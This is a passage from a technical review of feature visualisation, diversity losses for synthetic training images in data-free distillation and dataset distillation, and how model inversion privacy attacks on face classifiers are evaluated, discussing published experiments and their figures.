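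Class outputs can look polysemantic when they are not. Leopards and lizards appear among the 1,000 images that most activate the "ostrich" output, but only about 50 ostrich images are available, so other images have to fill the remaining places. Because of channels like the one for cats and cars, *Feature Visualization* concludes that individual neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, and it also looks at combinations of neurons.

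### What a single image can establish

A synthesised image with a high response proves only that the neuron responds strongly to at least one input. Some parts of the image may not contribute, other kinds of image may work just as well, and the neuron may not respond to anything similar in real photographs.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) formalised the limits of feature visualisation. They treat a neuron as a function f that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every image, and assume that feature visualisation works perfectly, so a user knows the images with the highest and lowest responses and both values. They then ask how well the user can predict the response to a new image.

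Without further knowledge, the only safe prediction is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, which can be wrong by half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that f is a neural network or that it always rises in the same direction. For example, suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The function might stay close to 0 until just before the end, or jump almost to 1 right after the start, so the response at 0.5 could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

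Even if a function is linear, knowing where it is lowest and highest may not determine its response elsewhere once the input has two numbers. Suppose the response is ax + by, where x and y range from 0 to 1, and a and b are positive and add up to 1. For every choice of a, the lowest response is 0 at (0, 0) and the highest is 1 at (1, 1). But the response at (1, 0) is a, which could be 0.01 or 0.99.

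A varied set of images tells the user the function's value at more points, but if nothing else about the function is known, no finite number of points constrains its values elsewhere. However, the proofs concern worst-case guarantees. Real networks may be more regular, so experiments are needed to test whether people can predict their responses in practice.

### How well people predict a neuron's response

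In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel of Inception V1. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the channel very strongly, when the other activated it very weakly. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs that strongly activate the channel. In some conditions, participants also saw images that activate it very weakly.

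In the first experiment, ten participants who knew about neural networks each saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images per channel. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and were faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance (50%). In a second experiment, which compared different numbers of images with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, experts and laypeople did not differ significantly.

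Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering about 16% of it. One copy had the square where it reduced the channel's response most, and the other had it where it reduced the response least. Participants had to pick the copy that produced the stronger response. Each condition had fifty online participants, who saw either nine strongly activating reference images or none.

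| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | One strong | 64% | 73% | – |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Nine strong | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the harder task, every kind of reference image helped slightly, and none was significantly better than another. A mixture of synthetic images and photographs did no better, and neither did photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The two researchers who led the study also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have given an accuracy of 63%.

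This is a problem for one of the main arguments for synthetic images. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates what causes a response from what occurs alongside it, such as a dog's eyes from the rest of its face. If so, people who saw synthetic images should have been better at predicting which covered patch mattered. But covering a square of fixed size is a coarse test, because the square may cover both the cause and its surroundings.

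Both studies showed varied synthetic images, so a lack of variety does not easily explain the poor results. Borowski and colleagues used the diversity term whenever they showed more than one synthetic image, and Zimmermann and colleagues used nine diverse images. Neither study tested nine synthetic images made without the term, so the rise from 64% to 72% in the second experiment combines the effects of showing more images, increasing their variety and adding weakly activating images. The same change produced a larger rise with photographs, from 73% to 91%, and the eighteen synthetic images were about as useful as one photograph.

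The tests also provide little evidence about rare facets. The reference and test photographs were both chosen from those with the most extreme responses. Ranking photographs by response can select a narrow part of a class, as the cardoon photographs showed, so participants may have seen the same dominant facet in both sets. A useful test of diversity would include photographs from a facet that produces, say, 70% of the maximum response, and would compare people who had seen that facet with people who had not.

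The results also cover only one method on one network. In the later study by Fel and colleagues, MACO images helped participants more than Fourier images did, so better priors can make synthetic images more useful.

### Whether real photographs use the same units

Even if the predictions were good, a network might process synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the class outputs of Inception V1. For each class, they recorded the activations in every layer for photographs and synthetic images, then measured how similarly the units ranked from most to least active. They scaled the result so that 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

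Synthetic images and photographs of the same class had close to zero similarity over the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to synthetic crocodiles than to photographs of flowers or pizza. Similarity rose in the last third, but this rise is less informative because the search had directly optimised the output of the last layer.

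This is good evidence that a synthetic image can be recognisable as a crocodile without activating the network the way a photograph of one does. Some of the difference probably comes from the synthetic images' unusual colours and textures, so a method with a stronger image prior might produce activations closer to those from photographs. The experiment does not compare different priors, nor does it compare varied sets of images with repetitive ones.

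Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, which never respond to any image in the ImageNet training set. These made up between 2.28% and 4.36% of the units in three ResNets. In ResNet-50, 156 entire channels were silent, and the visualisations of those they examined looked just like those of other channels. A clear visualisation, or a varied set of them, therefore does not prove that a channel contributes to classifying real photographs. They could also alter networks to produce arbitrary visualisations with almost no change in accuracy.

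They suggest training networks whose units behave more simply, so that a few images reveal more about each unit. The evidence for this is preliminary. People found units easier to interpret when the first two steps of the search, starting from a photograph, followed a straighter path (the rank correlation between turning angle and interpretability was −0.36). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and no longer significant.

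## Making synthetic training sets varied

In data-free knowledge distillation, a student network learns from images synthesised using its teacher. Training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's class probabilities on these images, so a lack of variety in them can measurably reduce the student's accuracy. If every synthetic image of a cinema shows a facade, the divergence can reach zero while the student still misclassifies interiors. If half of the real test photographs of cinemas show interiors, the student's accuracy on that class could be as low as 50%.

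Student accuracy measures variety only indirectly, because it also depends on how realistic the images are, how many there are and how the student trains.

### Contrastive model inversion

DeepInversion matches the teacher's stored batch statistics but doesn't reward images for differing from one another. Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, add such a reward and call their method CMI. They start with a loss that combines three existing terms:

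L_inv = α L_bn + β L_cls + γ L_adv.

L_bn measures the mismatch with the batch statistics, L_cls is the cross-entropy for the target class, and L_adv falls as the teacher and student disagree more. Many different images give low values for all three losses, but none of the losses prevents the search from returning near-copies of one image.

Rewarding variety requires a way to compare images. Fang and colleagues train a small network h that turns the teacher's features into a new vector, and they compare these vectors by cosine similarity. The input to h includes features from intermediate layers, where more of the variation within a class may remain. They don't use the distance between the teacher's features directly because the teacher was never trained to measure similarity. That distance also has no upper limit, so it is unclear how large it should be.

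The training of h uses contrastive learning, which treats every image as a class of its own. Two views of the same image, such as the whole picture and a crop, should have similar vectors, and different images should have dissimilar ones. The loss is

L_cr = −E_i log[ exp(sim(x_i, x_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(x_i, x_j⁻)/τ) ],

where x_i⁺ is the second view of image x_i, the x_j⁻ are the other images, and τ is a temperature. A low temperature makes the loss depend mostly on the other images that are most similar to x_i.

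The table shows the loss for three sets of ten images at a temperature of 0.1. Copies and crops of an image have similarity 1 to it, and different images have similarity 0.

| Set of ten images | Average dissimilarity | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one image | 0 | 2.20 |
| Five pairs of duplicates | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Ten different images | 0.90 | −7.80 |

Unlike average dissimilarity, the contrastive loss clearly separates the last two sets. Fang and colleagues also define diversity directly and state that it is the reciprocal of this loss, up to a constant, but this does not follow from their definitions because the loss contains a logarithm that the diversity measure lacks. For a single image, though, diversity rises as the loss falls.

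The full algorithm is:

1. Start with an empty memory bank and a randomly initialised h.
2. Initialise a new generator and draw a batch of latent codes.
3. Generate the images and draw a sample of earlier images from the memory bank.
4. Compute α_cr L_cr for the new and earlier images together, plus β_inv L_inv for the new images alone.
5. Update the codes, the generator's weights and h, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of iterations.
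6. Add the finished images to the bank and return to step 2.

The memory bank lets each batch differ from earlier ones, which independent runs cannot do. Because the generator restarts, it has to produce only a small part of the dataset each time.

One weakness is that h trains on the same loss as the images, so the loss can fall either because the images become more varied or because h gets better at telling similar images apart. Matching each crop to its whole image limits the second effect somewhat, since h can't rely on a detail that the crop leaves out.

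Fang and colleagues also change L_adv. Adaptive DeepInversion rewards any disagreement between teacher and student, which can favour outliers. CMI rewards disagreement only when both networks choose the same class, with the aim of producing images near the teacher's decision boundary. For example, if the teacher's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), CMI counts the disagreement when the student's are (0.6, 0.4) but not when they are (0.4, 0.6).

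### How much of CMI's gain comes from diversity

The table shows students' accuracy on real test images. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers are its depth and width. DFQ is an earlier method that trains a single generator. Asterisks mark results that Fang and colleagues got by running the earlier method themselves.

| Dataset, teacher and student | Adaptive DeepInversion | DFQ | CMI | Student trained on real data |
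|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 | 93.26% | 94.61% | 94.84% | 95.20% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-1 | 83.04%* | 86.14% | 90.01% | 91.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 | 61.32%* | 77.01% | 77.04% | 77.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-1 | 53.77%* | 54.77%* | 57.91% | 65.31% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 | – | 63.73% | 64.01% | 64.87% |

CMI's lead over DFQ is small with the ResNet-34 teacher, where DFQ nearly matches training on real data. Another generator-based method, LS-GDFD, beat CMI on the first pair, with 95.02%. CMI's lead over DFQ is larger with WRN-40-2, which has about a tenth as many parameters as ResNet-34 and probably stores less information about its training images.

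Fang and colleagues also compare the images by eye. DeepInversion's frogs have similar colours and backgrounds. DFQ's images look better individually but are more repetitive. CMI's images vary in background, style and pose.

CMI changes several things at once, so its lead cannot all be due to the contrastive loss. An ablation removes one part at a time, and its full-method results match those for the WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-1 pair.

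| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full CMI | 90.01% | 57.91% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 85.97% | 56.41% |
| Without the generator, updating pixels directly | 83.65% | 54.15% |
| Without the new adversarial loss | 87.71% | 56.88% |

Full CMI leads adaptive DeepInversion by 6.97 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.14 on CIFAR-100. Removing the contrastive loss shrinks those leads by 4.04 and 1.50 points, or 58% and 36%. These shares are rough because CMI's parts interact. On CIFAR-10, the drops from removing each of three parts separately add up to 12.70 points, far more than the whole lead.

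Removing the generator hurts results even more than removing the contrastive loss. Because a generator is mainly an image prior, this suggests that realism matters at least as much as the explicit reward for variety. But removing the generator also weakens the contrastive loss. The loss's gradient passes only through the cropped view, so when the search updates pixels directly, the loss changes only those inside the crop.

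About half of the four-point gain depends on the network h. When Fang and colleagues removed h and compared images in the teacher's own feature space, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.15%, compared with 88.57% with a linear h and 90.01% with the usual non-linear one. One might expect h to help if the teacher's late features keep little of the variation within a class.

Fang and colleagues report FID, which mixes diversity with fidelity, but no separate diversity score. They compute FID at three depths of the feature network. Features from early layers describe mainly colours and textures, and those from the last layer describe content.

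| Images for CIFAR-10 | FID, first layer measured | FID, last layer measured |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive DeepInversion | 2.021 | 84.69 |
| CMI, contrastive weight 0 | 0.713 | 77.49 |
| CMI, contrastive weight 0.4 | 0.177 | 62.12 |
| CMI, contrastive weight 0.8 | 0.140 | 62.63 |

As the contrastive weight rises from 0 to 0.8, FID falls by 80% at the first layer but only 19% at the last. Much of the improvement may therefore be in colours and textures rather than new facets. There is good evidence that the contrastive loss helps students, but it doesn't show how many facets of each class the loss recovers.

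### Varied target probabilities

A class loss usually has the same target for every image, a probability of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks* (Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues, 2019) instead gives each image its own target, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1.

Realistic targets should mix classes that look alike. The teacher's last layer has a weight vector w_i for each class, and Nayak and colleagues treat it as a template. The similarity of two classes is

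C(i, j) = w_i·w_j / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖).

The rescaled similarities of class k to all the classes are the parameters of its Dirichlet distribution, so targets for "cat" give more probability to "dog" than to "aeroplane". For each target, gradient descent changes a random image until the teacher's output matches that target.

A scaling factor β, which multiplies the parameters, controls how much the targets vary. If the parameters for "cat" are 1 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.1 for "aeroplane", the average target is (0.59, 0.35, 0.06) for any β. The standard deviation of the cat probability is 0.12 with β = 10, 0.30 with β = 1 and 0.45 with β = 0.1. With a much smaller β, nearly every target has almost all its probability on one class, so the variety within a class disappears again. In this example, that one class would be "dog" in about 35% of the draws for "cat". Nayak and colleagues recommend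 a β of 0.1, 1 or a mixture of the two.

Varied targets make images differ in ways that affect the teacher's output. They may help find different facets of a class if, for example, the teacher assigns some probability for "theatre curtain" to cinema interiors but not to facades. But if it assigns 99% for "cinema" to both typical facades and typical interiors, no choice of target distinguishes them.

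The synthetic images for CIFAR-10 looked very unlike real photographs, as expected from an objective with no image prior. Such images can still be useful for training. On handwritten digits, a student trained by distillation on the 60,000 real images reached 99.25% accuracy. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021), an extended version of the work, reports that 24,000 synthetic images brought a student close to this level. However, handwritten digits are an easy test, and similar accuracy does not show that the synthetic images cover the many ways of writing each digit.

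### Generators that ignore their noise

Many distillation methods train one conditional generator, G(z, y), which turns random noise z and a class label y into an image. Varying z is meant to produce different images of the same class, but a loss that scores only the class does not penalize the generator for producing the same image for every z.

In the one-dimensional example, take the facet around 3 and a generator G(z) = c + az, where z is either −1 or 1. If the class loss is half the squared distance from 3, its average is

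((c − 3)² + a²)/2.

The minimum is at c = 3 and a = 0, so the best generator returns the same image for every z. Longer training would not fix this collapse, because it is part of the optimum.

Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, use a loss that ties the distance between outputs to the distance between noise vectors. They want to remove the effect of certain training examples from a network, such as sevens with a crossbar that someone had labelled as twos. Most of the training data are unavailable, so images from a generator have to replace them. The loss, which they adapted from earlier work by Yoo and colleagues, is

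L_div = exp(−Σ_{i,j} ‖z_i − z_j‖ · d_ij),

where the sum runs over pairs of images with the same label, and d_ij is the distance between their features in the classifier. Yoo and colleagues had used the distance between pixels. L_div equals 1 if all the images are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Pairs with distant noise vectors count for more, so similar noise can still produce similar images.

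In the one-dimensional example, the noise values are 2 apart and the outputs are 2a apart, so L_div is exp(−4a) for positive a. Adding it to the class loss with a weight of 1 moves the minimum to a ≈ 0.51. The generator now returns 2.49 and 3.51, so it uses the noise, but both images still belong to the same facet.

The loss also has a weakness with larger batches, because the sum is inside the exponential. For example, suppose a batch has ten images of one class whose noise vectors are all 1 apart. If nine images are identical and the tenth differs from them by 1, nine pairs contribute to the sum and the loss is exp(−9), or about 0.0001, which leaves almost no gradient to separate the nine identical images. Taking the exponential of each pair's term separately would avoid this.

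Yoon and colleagues did not test what this loss contributes, since their ablation covers only other terms. When they made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget trucks, its accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 92.7% to between 86% and 90%. They suggest that the quality and diversity of the generated images may be partly why.

### Network inversion with partly hidden labels

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, also report that a conditional generator collapses if cross-entropy is its only loss. Part of their remedy is to hide the label in a random vector. For each image, they draw one random number per class and apply softmax, and the class with the largest value becomes the target class. With three classes, one image might get (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and another (0.91, 0.05, 0.05). Both vectors stand for the first class, but the loss also includes a KL divergence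 between each image's vector and the classifier's output, so the two images are trained toward different classifier outputs.

The generator has to learn that the largest entry determines the class, and Suhail and Sethi expect this to discourage shortcuts. But the label is only partly hidden, because at a later stage the generator also receives a square matrix with ones in the row and column of the target class, which identifies the class directly.

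They also apply heavy dropout, which switches off random units in the generator, and minimise the average cosine similarity between the classifier's features for different images in a batch of n:

L_cos = Σ_{i≠j} cos(h_i, h_j) / (n(n − 1)).

This average includes pairs from different classes. A batch with ten images from each of ten classes has 9,900 ordered pairs, and only 900 pair images from the same class. Suppose the ten images of each class are identical, and the angles between the features of different classes are equal and as wide as possible, with a cosine of −1/9. The average is then −0.0101, the lowest value that any 100 vectors can reach. If all 100 images instead had perpendicular features, the average would be 0, so complete collapse within every class can score better than 100 distinct images.

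Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, use a further term that helps with this problem:

L_ortho = Σ_{i,j} (G_ij − δ_ij)² / n².

Here G_ij is the inner product of the features of images i and j, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. This Gram matrix compares images, unlike the one in *Feature Visualization*, which compares channels within one image. For features of length 1, the term is about 0.10 for the collapsed batch and 0 for the batch with perpendicular features. It therefore penalises repetition within a class, but the class loss counteracts it because it tends to align features of the same class.

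The evidence for diversity in both works is qualitative, consisting of sample images and, in the longer work, two-dimensional plots of the classifier's features. Each column of samples comes from a different generator, so the differences along a row partly reflect separate training runs rather than the variety of any one generator. The plots show two clusters for each class, and more when the cosine term has a higher weight. But the loss directly spreads these features, so the clusters may not correspond to facets of the real class. The generators' images received the intended label over 95% of the time, which confirms their class but doesn't measure how varied they are. Both works leave quantitative measurement of diversity to future research.

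*TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025) reports better results, but for a different purpose. It uses inverted images to help a classifier reject inputs that belong to none of its classes. It adds a "garbage" class that at first contains only random noise. After each pass through the training data, a generator inverts the classifier, and the resulting images join the garbage class if the classifier's uncertainty on them is more than half a standard deviation above its average on training images.

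A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 in this way sent 88.2% of photographs of house numbers to the garbage class, compared with 25.1% when the class contained only noise. A classifier trained on handwritten digits sent 89.5% of clothing images to the garbage class, compared with 23.4% with only noise. The comparison classifiers were trained without any inverted images, so these gains do not show whether the images needed to be varied.

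*TIE* also writes its cosine term as 1 − cos in a loss that the generator minimises. As written, this would reward similar features. The formula is probably wrong, because the text describes the term as a way to enforce diversity, and Suhail and colleagues raised its weight from 10 to as much as 100 to explore more of the input space.

### Variety between classes and within them

Some diversity losses address only the balance between classes. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, train a clone of a classifier that reveals only its top label for each image. If their generator rarely produced some classes, the clone would learn little about them. They therefore minimise

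Σ_j α_j log α_j,

where α_j is the average probability that the clone gives to class j over a batch. With ten classes, the minimum is −log 10, or −2.30, when every average is 0.1. A batch with ten copies of one image per class reaches this minimum. So do 100 copies of a single image if the clone gives it a probability of 10% for every class. The loss can keep whole classes from disappearing, but it does nothing for the facets within a class.

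Quality can also differ between classes. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, examined a generator for CIFAR-10 partway through training. It produced fairly clear birds and frogs, but its images of weaker classes were close to abstract noise, and the student trained equally on all of them. Lyu and colleagues attribute the uneven quality to the teacher's uneven accuracy and to a generator that relies too heavily on particular frequencies.

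To add variety, Lyu and colleagues split the generator's internal features into waves. They randomly rescale the waves' amplitudes and mix in amplitudes from another class, but keep the phases, so a bird might take on some of a frog's texture while keeping its own shape. This also distorts some images, and the Inception Score, which does not measure variety within a class, fluctuated during training. They attribute part of this instability to a conflict between the flat distribution that diversity requires and the sharp one that is best for teaching the student. To make training more stable, they add a second task in which the method removes the strongest frequencies and a decoder restores them.

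### Diversity and student accuracy

*Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) measures coverage. On CIFAR-10, 42% of the teacher's training images had one of the method's synthetic images in their neighbourhood, compared with 29% for images from a standard GAN. The method needs a few real images to start with, so it is not data-free. Those images alone covered only 18%, as expected of a small set.

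Student accuracy can improve without better images. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes its synthetic CIFAR-10 images as not very satisfactory, yet its student outperformed those of the other methods it compared. The paper credits changes to the distillation loss and the supervision. Higher student accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one image set is more diverse than another, unless the student trains the same way on both.

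The variety can also come from outside the teacher. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation*, first synthesise images with a contrastive loss and a memory bank, much as in CMI. They then use Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge collection of other pictures, to produce variants of each image, and discard variants whose features differ too much from the original's. This is a sensible way to train a student when a suitable image generator is available. However, the variants are weaker evidence of what the teacher has learned, because Stable Diffusion can add details that the teacher never encountered.

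### Dataset distillation

Dataset distillation compresses the real training data into a few synthetic images per class. Researchers can compare these images with the real ones, which makes missing variety easier to detect.

Even so, the images often repeat. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2026) traces this to methods that match batch statistics across a mixture of classes and generate each image of a class independently. As in the earlier example of libraries and identical cinemas, differences between classes can supply the variance that images within a class lack. The paper proposes optimising several images of one class together, with supervision specific to that class. It checks the result by measuring the average cosine similarity between features within a class and the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the synthetic and real distributions.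 Both should be low. Using both makes sense because noise could lower the similarity without resembling the real data.

*PRISM* attributes the repetition to relying on one teacher, whose biases shape every image. It uses one network for the class predictions and another for the batch statistics, and reports much more diversity within classes than the earlier method SRe2L.

Real photographs are a strong baseline for the variety of a synthetic training set. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) compares distilled images with coresets, which are small selections of real training images. For the class "bald eagle", a selection method called AUM chose birds with varied poses, backgrounds and lighting. Two distillation methods often repeated the same posture or background, and a third produced visible artefacts. The diversity scores and FID were consistent with these differences.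 If the real data are available, a synthetic set may well be less varied than a well-chosen selection of them, so it needs some other advantage.

For the same reason, a distilled set of ten images per class cannot cover much of a class by itself. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026) therefore optimises each synthetic image together with many altered versions of it, so that the whole collection matches the real distribution as closely as possible. It compares the two using features from MoCo-v3, a network trained without class labels, and its objective has no classification term.

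A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the distilled set reached over 40% accuracy with 10 images per ImageNet class and over 52% with 50. Matching the distribution can therefore produce useful training images without maximising any class score. The method requires the real data, however, so someone who has only the classifier cannot use it.

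## What model inversion reveals about private training data

A synthetic training set can be useful even if its images look nothing like the original photographs. A privacy attack succeeds only if its images reveal something about the private data. A reconstructed image might support any of three claims:

- It contains features that the classifier uses to recognise the class.
- It resembles the person or kind of object that the class represents.
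- It reproduces a particular training example.

As fooling images show, a high class score is direct evidence only that the image contains features the classifier uses. One has to compare the image with the real person to show that it resembles them, and with the training photographs to show that it reproduces any of them.

Getting the same image from every run adds little evidence, because the runs share the classifier, the prior and the search method and can all make the same mistake. The image contains a pattern that raises the class score, but it need not be a training example. Suppose an image is a single number, a person's two training photographs are at −0.5 and 0.5, and the score is the sum of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centered on each photograph. The only peak is at 0, so every run ends midway between the photographs and reproduces neither.

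### One person per class

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes the best-known early attack on images. Its attacks use the confidence values that a model returns with its predictions. In one test, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated whether a respondent to a lifestyle survey had admitted to cheating on a partner. In another, they recovered recognisable faces from a face recogniser, given only a person's name and access to the model. The faces were small greyscale images, and the networks were shallow.

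The attacker needed only a person's name because each class was one person. The attack could therefore succeed by producing a single typical face, so mode collapse gave the victim little protection.

Wang and colleagues also attacked a classifier of chest X-rays, where each class is a disease and contains scans of many patients. A typical image of such a class may show what the disease looks like, but that information is already in medical textbooks. The classifier does not need the differences between patients within a class for its diagnosis. The typical image therefore reveals little about any individual patient, unless the class contains very few patients or the network has memorised individual scans.

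### Generators trained on public images

*The Secret Revealer* (2019) introduced the now common approach of guiding the search with a GAN trained on public images. It also proved, under its assumptions, that classifiers with greater predictive power are more vulnerable to inversion because they link features and labels more strongly.

The same work found that differential privacy, in its standard form, did little to stop the attack. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. But a face recogniser may learn from dozens of photographs of each person, and it can still learn what they have in common even if no single photograph has much influence. This result is more consistent with attacks recovering a person's likeness than with attacks recovering particular photographs.

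*Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) showed that a single GAN can be used to attack many classifiers. This makes results easier to interpret, because the generator contains no information from the classifier under attack. Some other methods use the target classifier to train the generator, so the generator may already contain information about the private data before the search begins.

### What the generator adds

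The classifier with two pixels, (u, v), shows how a generator can add detail that the classifier never used. The classifier's logit is 2u, so the second pixel has no effect. If a generator can draw only images of the form (z, z), a search that stops at 99% confidence returns (2.30, 2.30). If it can draw only (z, −z), the search returns (2.30, −2.30). In both cases, reaching 99% confidence requires a first pixel of 2.30, and the generator determines the second.

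*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* describes the same effect for real generators. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and J the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every entry of the latent code. A small step of size η in the code changes the image by approximately

−η J Jᵀ g.

The image can therefore change only in ways that the generator can produce. In the two-pixel example, a gradient of (2, 0) becomes (2, 2) with the first generator, so the search changes both pixels equally.

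To measure how much of the gradient survives, the paper uses an alignment score,

‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖,

where P projects the gradient at right angles onto the directions available to the generator. The score is 0.71 in the two-pixel example. For a random gradient it is about √(k/d), where k is the length of the code and d the number of colour values. With 100 entries in the code and an image of 64 by 64 pixels, that is about 0.09. Face classifiers with ordinary training scored only slightly above the random level, so most of their gradient pointed in directions the generator could not follow. Even so, the classifiers' confidence in the target rose steadily, because a small component can steer the search over many steps.

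The paper's hypothesis is that classifiers with better-aligned gradients leak more about their training data. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned a face classifier to raise a related score that measures this alignment on the training images. As the score rose from 0.175 to 0.339, the attack's success rate rose only slightly, from 77.92% to 80.76%. At a score of 0.406, success fell to 69.72%, possibly because test accuracy had dropped from 96.53% to 91.80%.

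A larger comparison gives the hypothesis less support. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tried to predict leakage from the alignment score across 48 classifiers. On classifiers they had not used to fit the prediction, the pseudo-R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was only 0.085, compared with 0.598 when they used ordinary accuracy and accuracy under adversarial attack instead. The alignment score helps explain how a generator filters the gradient, but it seems to predict poorly which classifiers leak most.

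### Changing one part at a time

The most direct control would be to retrain the classifier with someone else's photographs in place of the target's, then repeat the attack on the same output with the same generator. If the results still resembled the original person, the resemblance could not have come from that person's photographs. Random samples from the generator would provide a second baseline, since some will resemble the target by chance.

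In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) compared different generators on the same classifier. They used Gemini 2.0, a language model that also accepts images, to judge whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. They also used the standard measure of success, how often a second classifier trained on the same private data assigns reconstructions to the target.

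When the generator was trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, the second classifier counted 95.85% of the reconstructions as successes and Gemini counted 34.46%. When it was trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art, the figures were 72.50% and 1.56%. Gemini also wrongly matched 4.41% of pairs of real photographs of different people, so the 1.56% is no evidence of resemblance.

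The classifier contained the same private information in both cases, but how much of it became visible depended on the generator. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a painted face may fail to match photographs even if its features are right.

Seven comparisons on CelebA avoid this difficulty by training the generator either on FFHQ or on CelebA photographs of people outside the private set. Gemini's success rates were 25 to 35 percentage points higher with the CelebA generators. Some of this advantage may come from similarity to the private photographs in cropping, lighting and style. The success rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

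Smith and colleagues kept the same generator and varied the classifier. They attacked 13 versions of a ResNet-152 trained to recognise the 530 people in FaceScrub, another collection of face photographs. Some versions included defences against model inversion. The standard success rate ranged from 5.8% to 82.3%, while random guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time. The attacked classifier therefore contributes much of what a second classifier recognises. But all 13 versions were trained on the same private dataset, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of that contribution came from the target's own photographs.

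### Success according to a second classifier

Ho and colleagues checked the standard measure in 27 set-ups. The table converts their percentages for two of these set-ups into counts per 1,000 reconstructions. The first set-up applies the method from *Plug & Play Attacks* to a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. The second applies a later attack, LOMMA, to a VGG16 trained on CelebA.

| Of 1,000 reconstructions | Plug & Play | LOMMA |
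|---|---|---|
| Gemini sees the target person | 284 | 799 |
| Of these, the second classifier accepts | 268 | 719 |
| Gemini sees someone else | 716 | 201 |
| Of these, the second classifier accepts | 645 | 182 |
| Share of accepted images that show someone else | 71% | 20% |

Ho and colleagues report false-positive rates of about 90% for both attacks, meaning that the second classifier accepted about 90% of the images that Gemini classified as someone other than the target. The share of successes that were false, shown in the last row, was much lower and differed greatly between the attacks.

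More seriously, the second classifier accepted matching and non-matching images at nearly the same rate. For LOMMA, it accepted 90.0% of the matches and 90.7% of the non-matches. If Gemini's judgements are right, the standard measure did not distinguish between them.

Ho and colleagues attribute many of the false successes to adversarial features, patterns that raise a classifier's score without making the image look like the class. These patterns often transfer between classifiers trained on similar data. In one set-up, a second classifier accepted 89.04% of the reconstructions that did not match the target, but only 0.94% of ordinary photographs of other people that were randomly labelled with target names.

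This is strong evidence that reconstructions have something random photographs lack, but the difference may not always be an adversarial pattern. A search for a particular person may find the right age, hair and face shape without producing a convincing likeness. The second classifier has to choose one of 530 people, so it may pick the target only because the other 529 look less similar. Photographs of lookalikes would be a better control than photographs of random people.

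The gap between the measures was smaller when each class was a breed of dog. The second classifier counted 81.98% of those reconstructions as successes and Gemini counted 74.58%. A breed may be easier to match than a person because an image can show a convincing spaniel without resembling any particular spaniel.

### Checking the judge

Gemini's answers also need checking. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups, and kept the 215 images on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people considered matches (59 of 62) and 22.88% of those they considered non-matches (35 of 153), so it counted 94 matches in total, compared with 62 by people.

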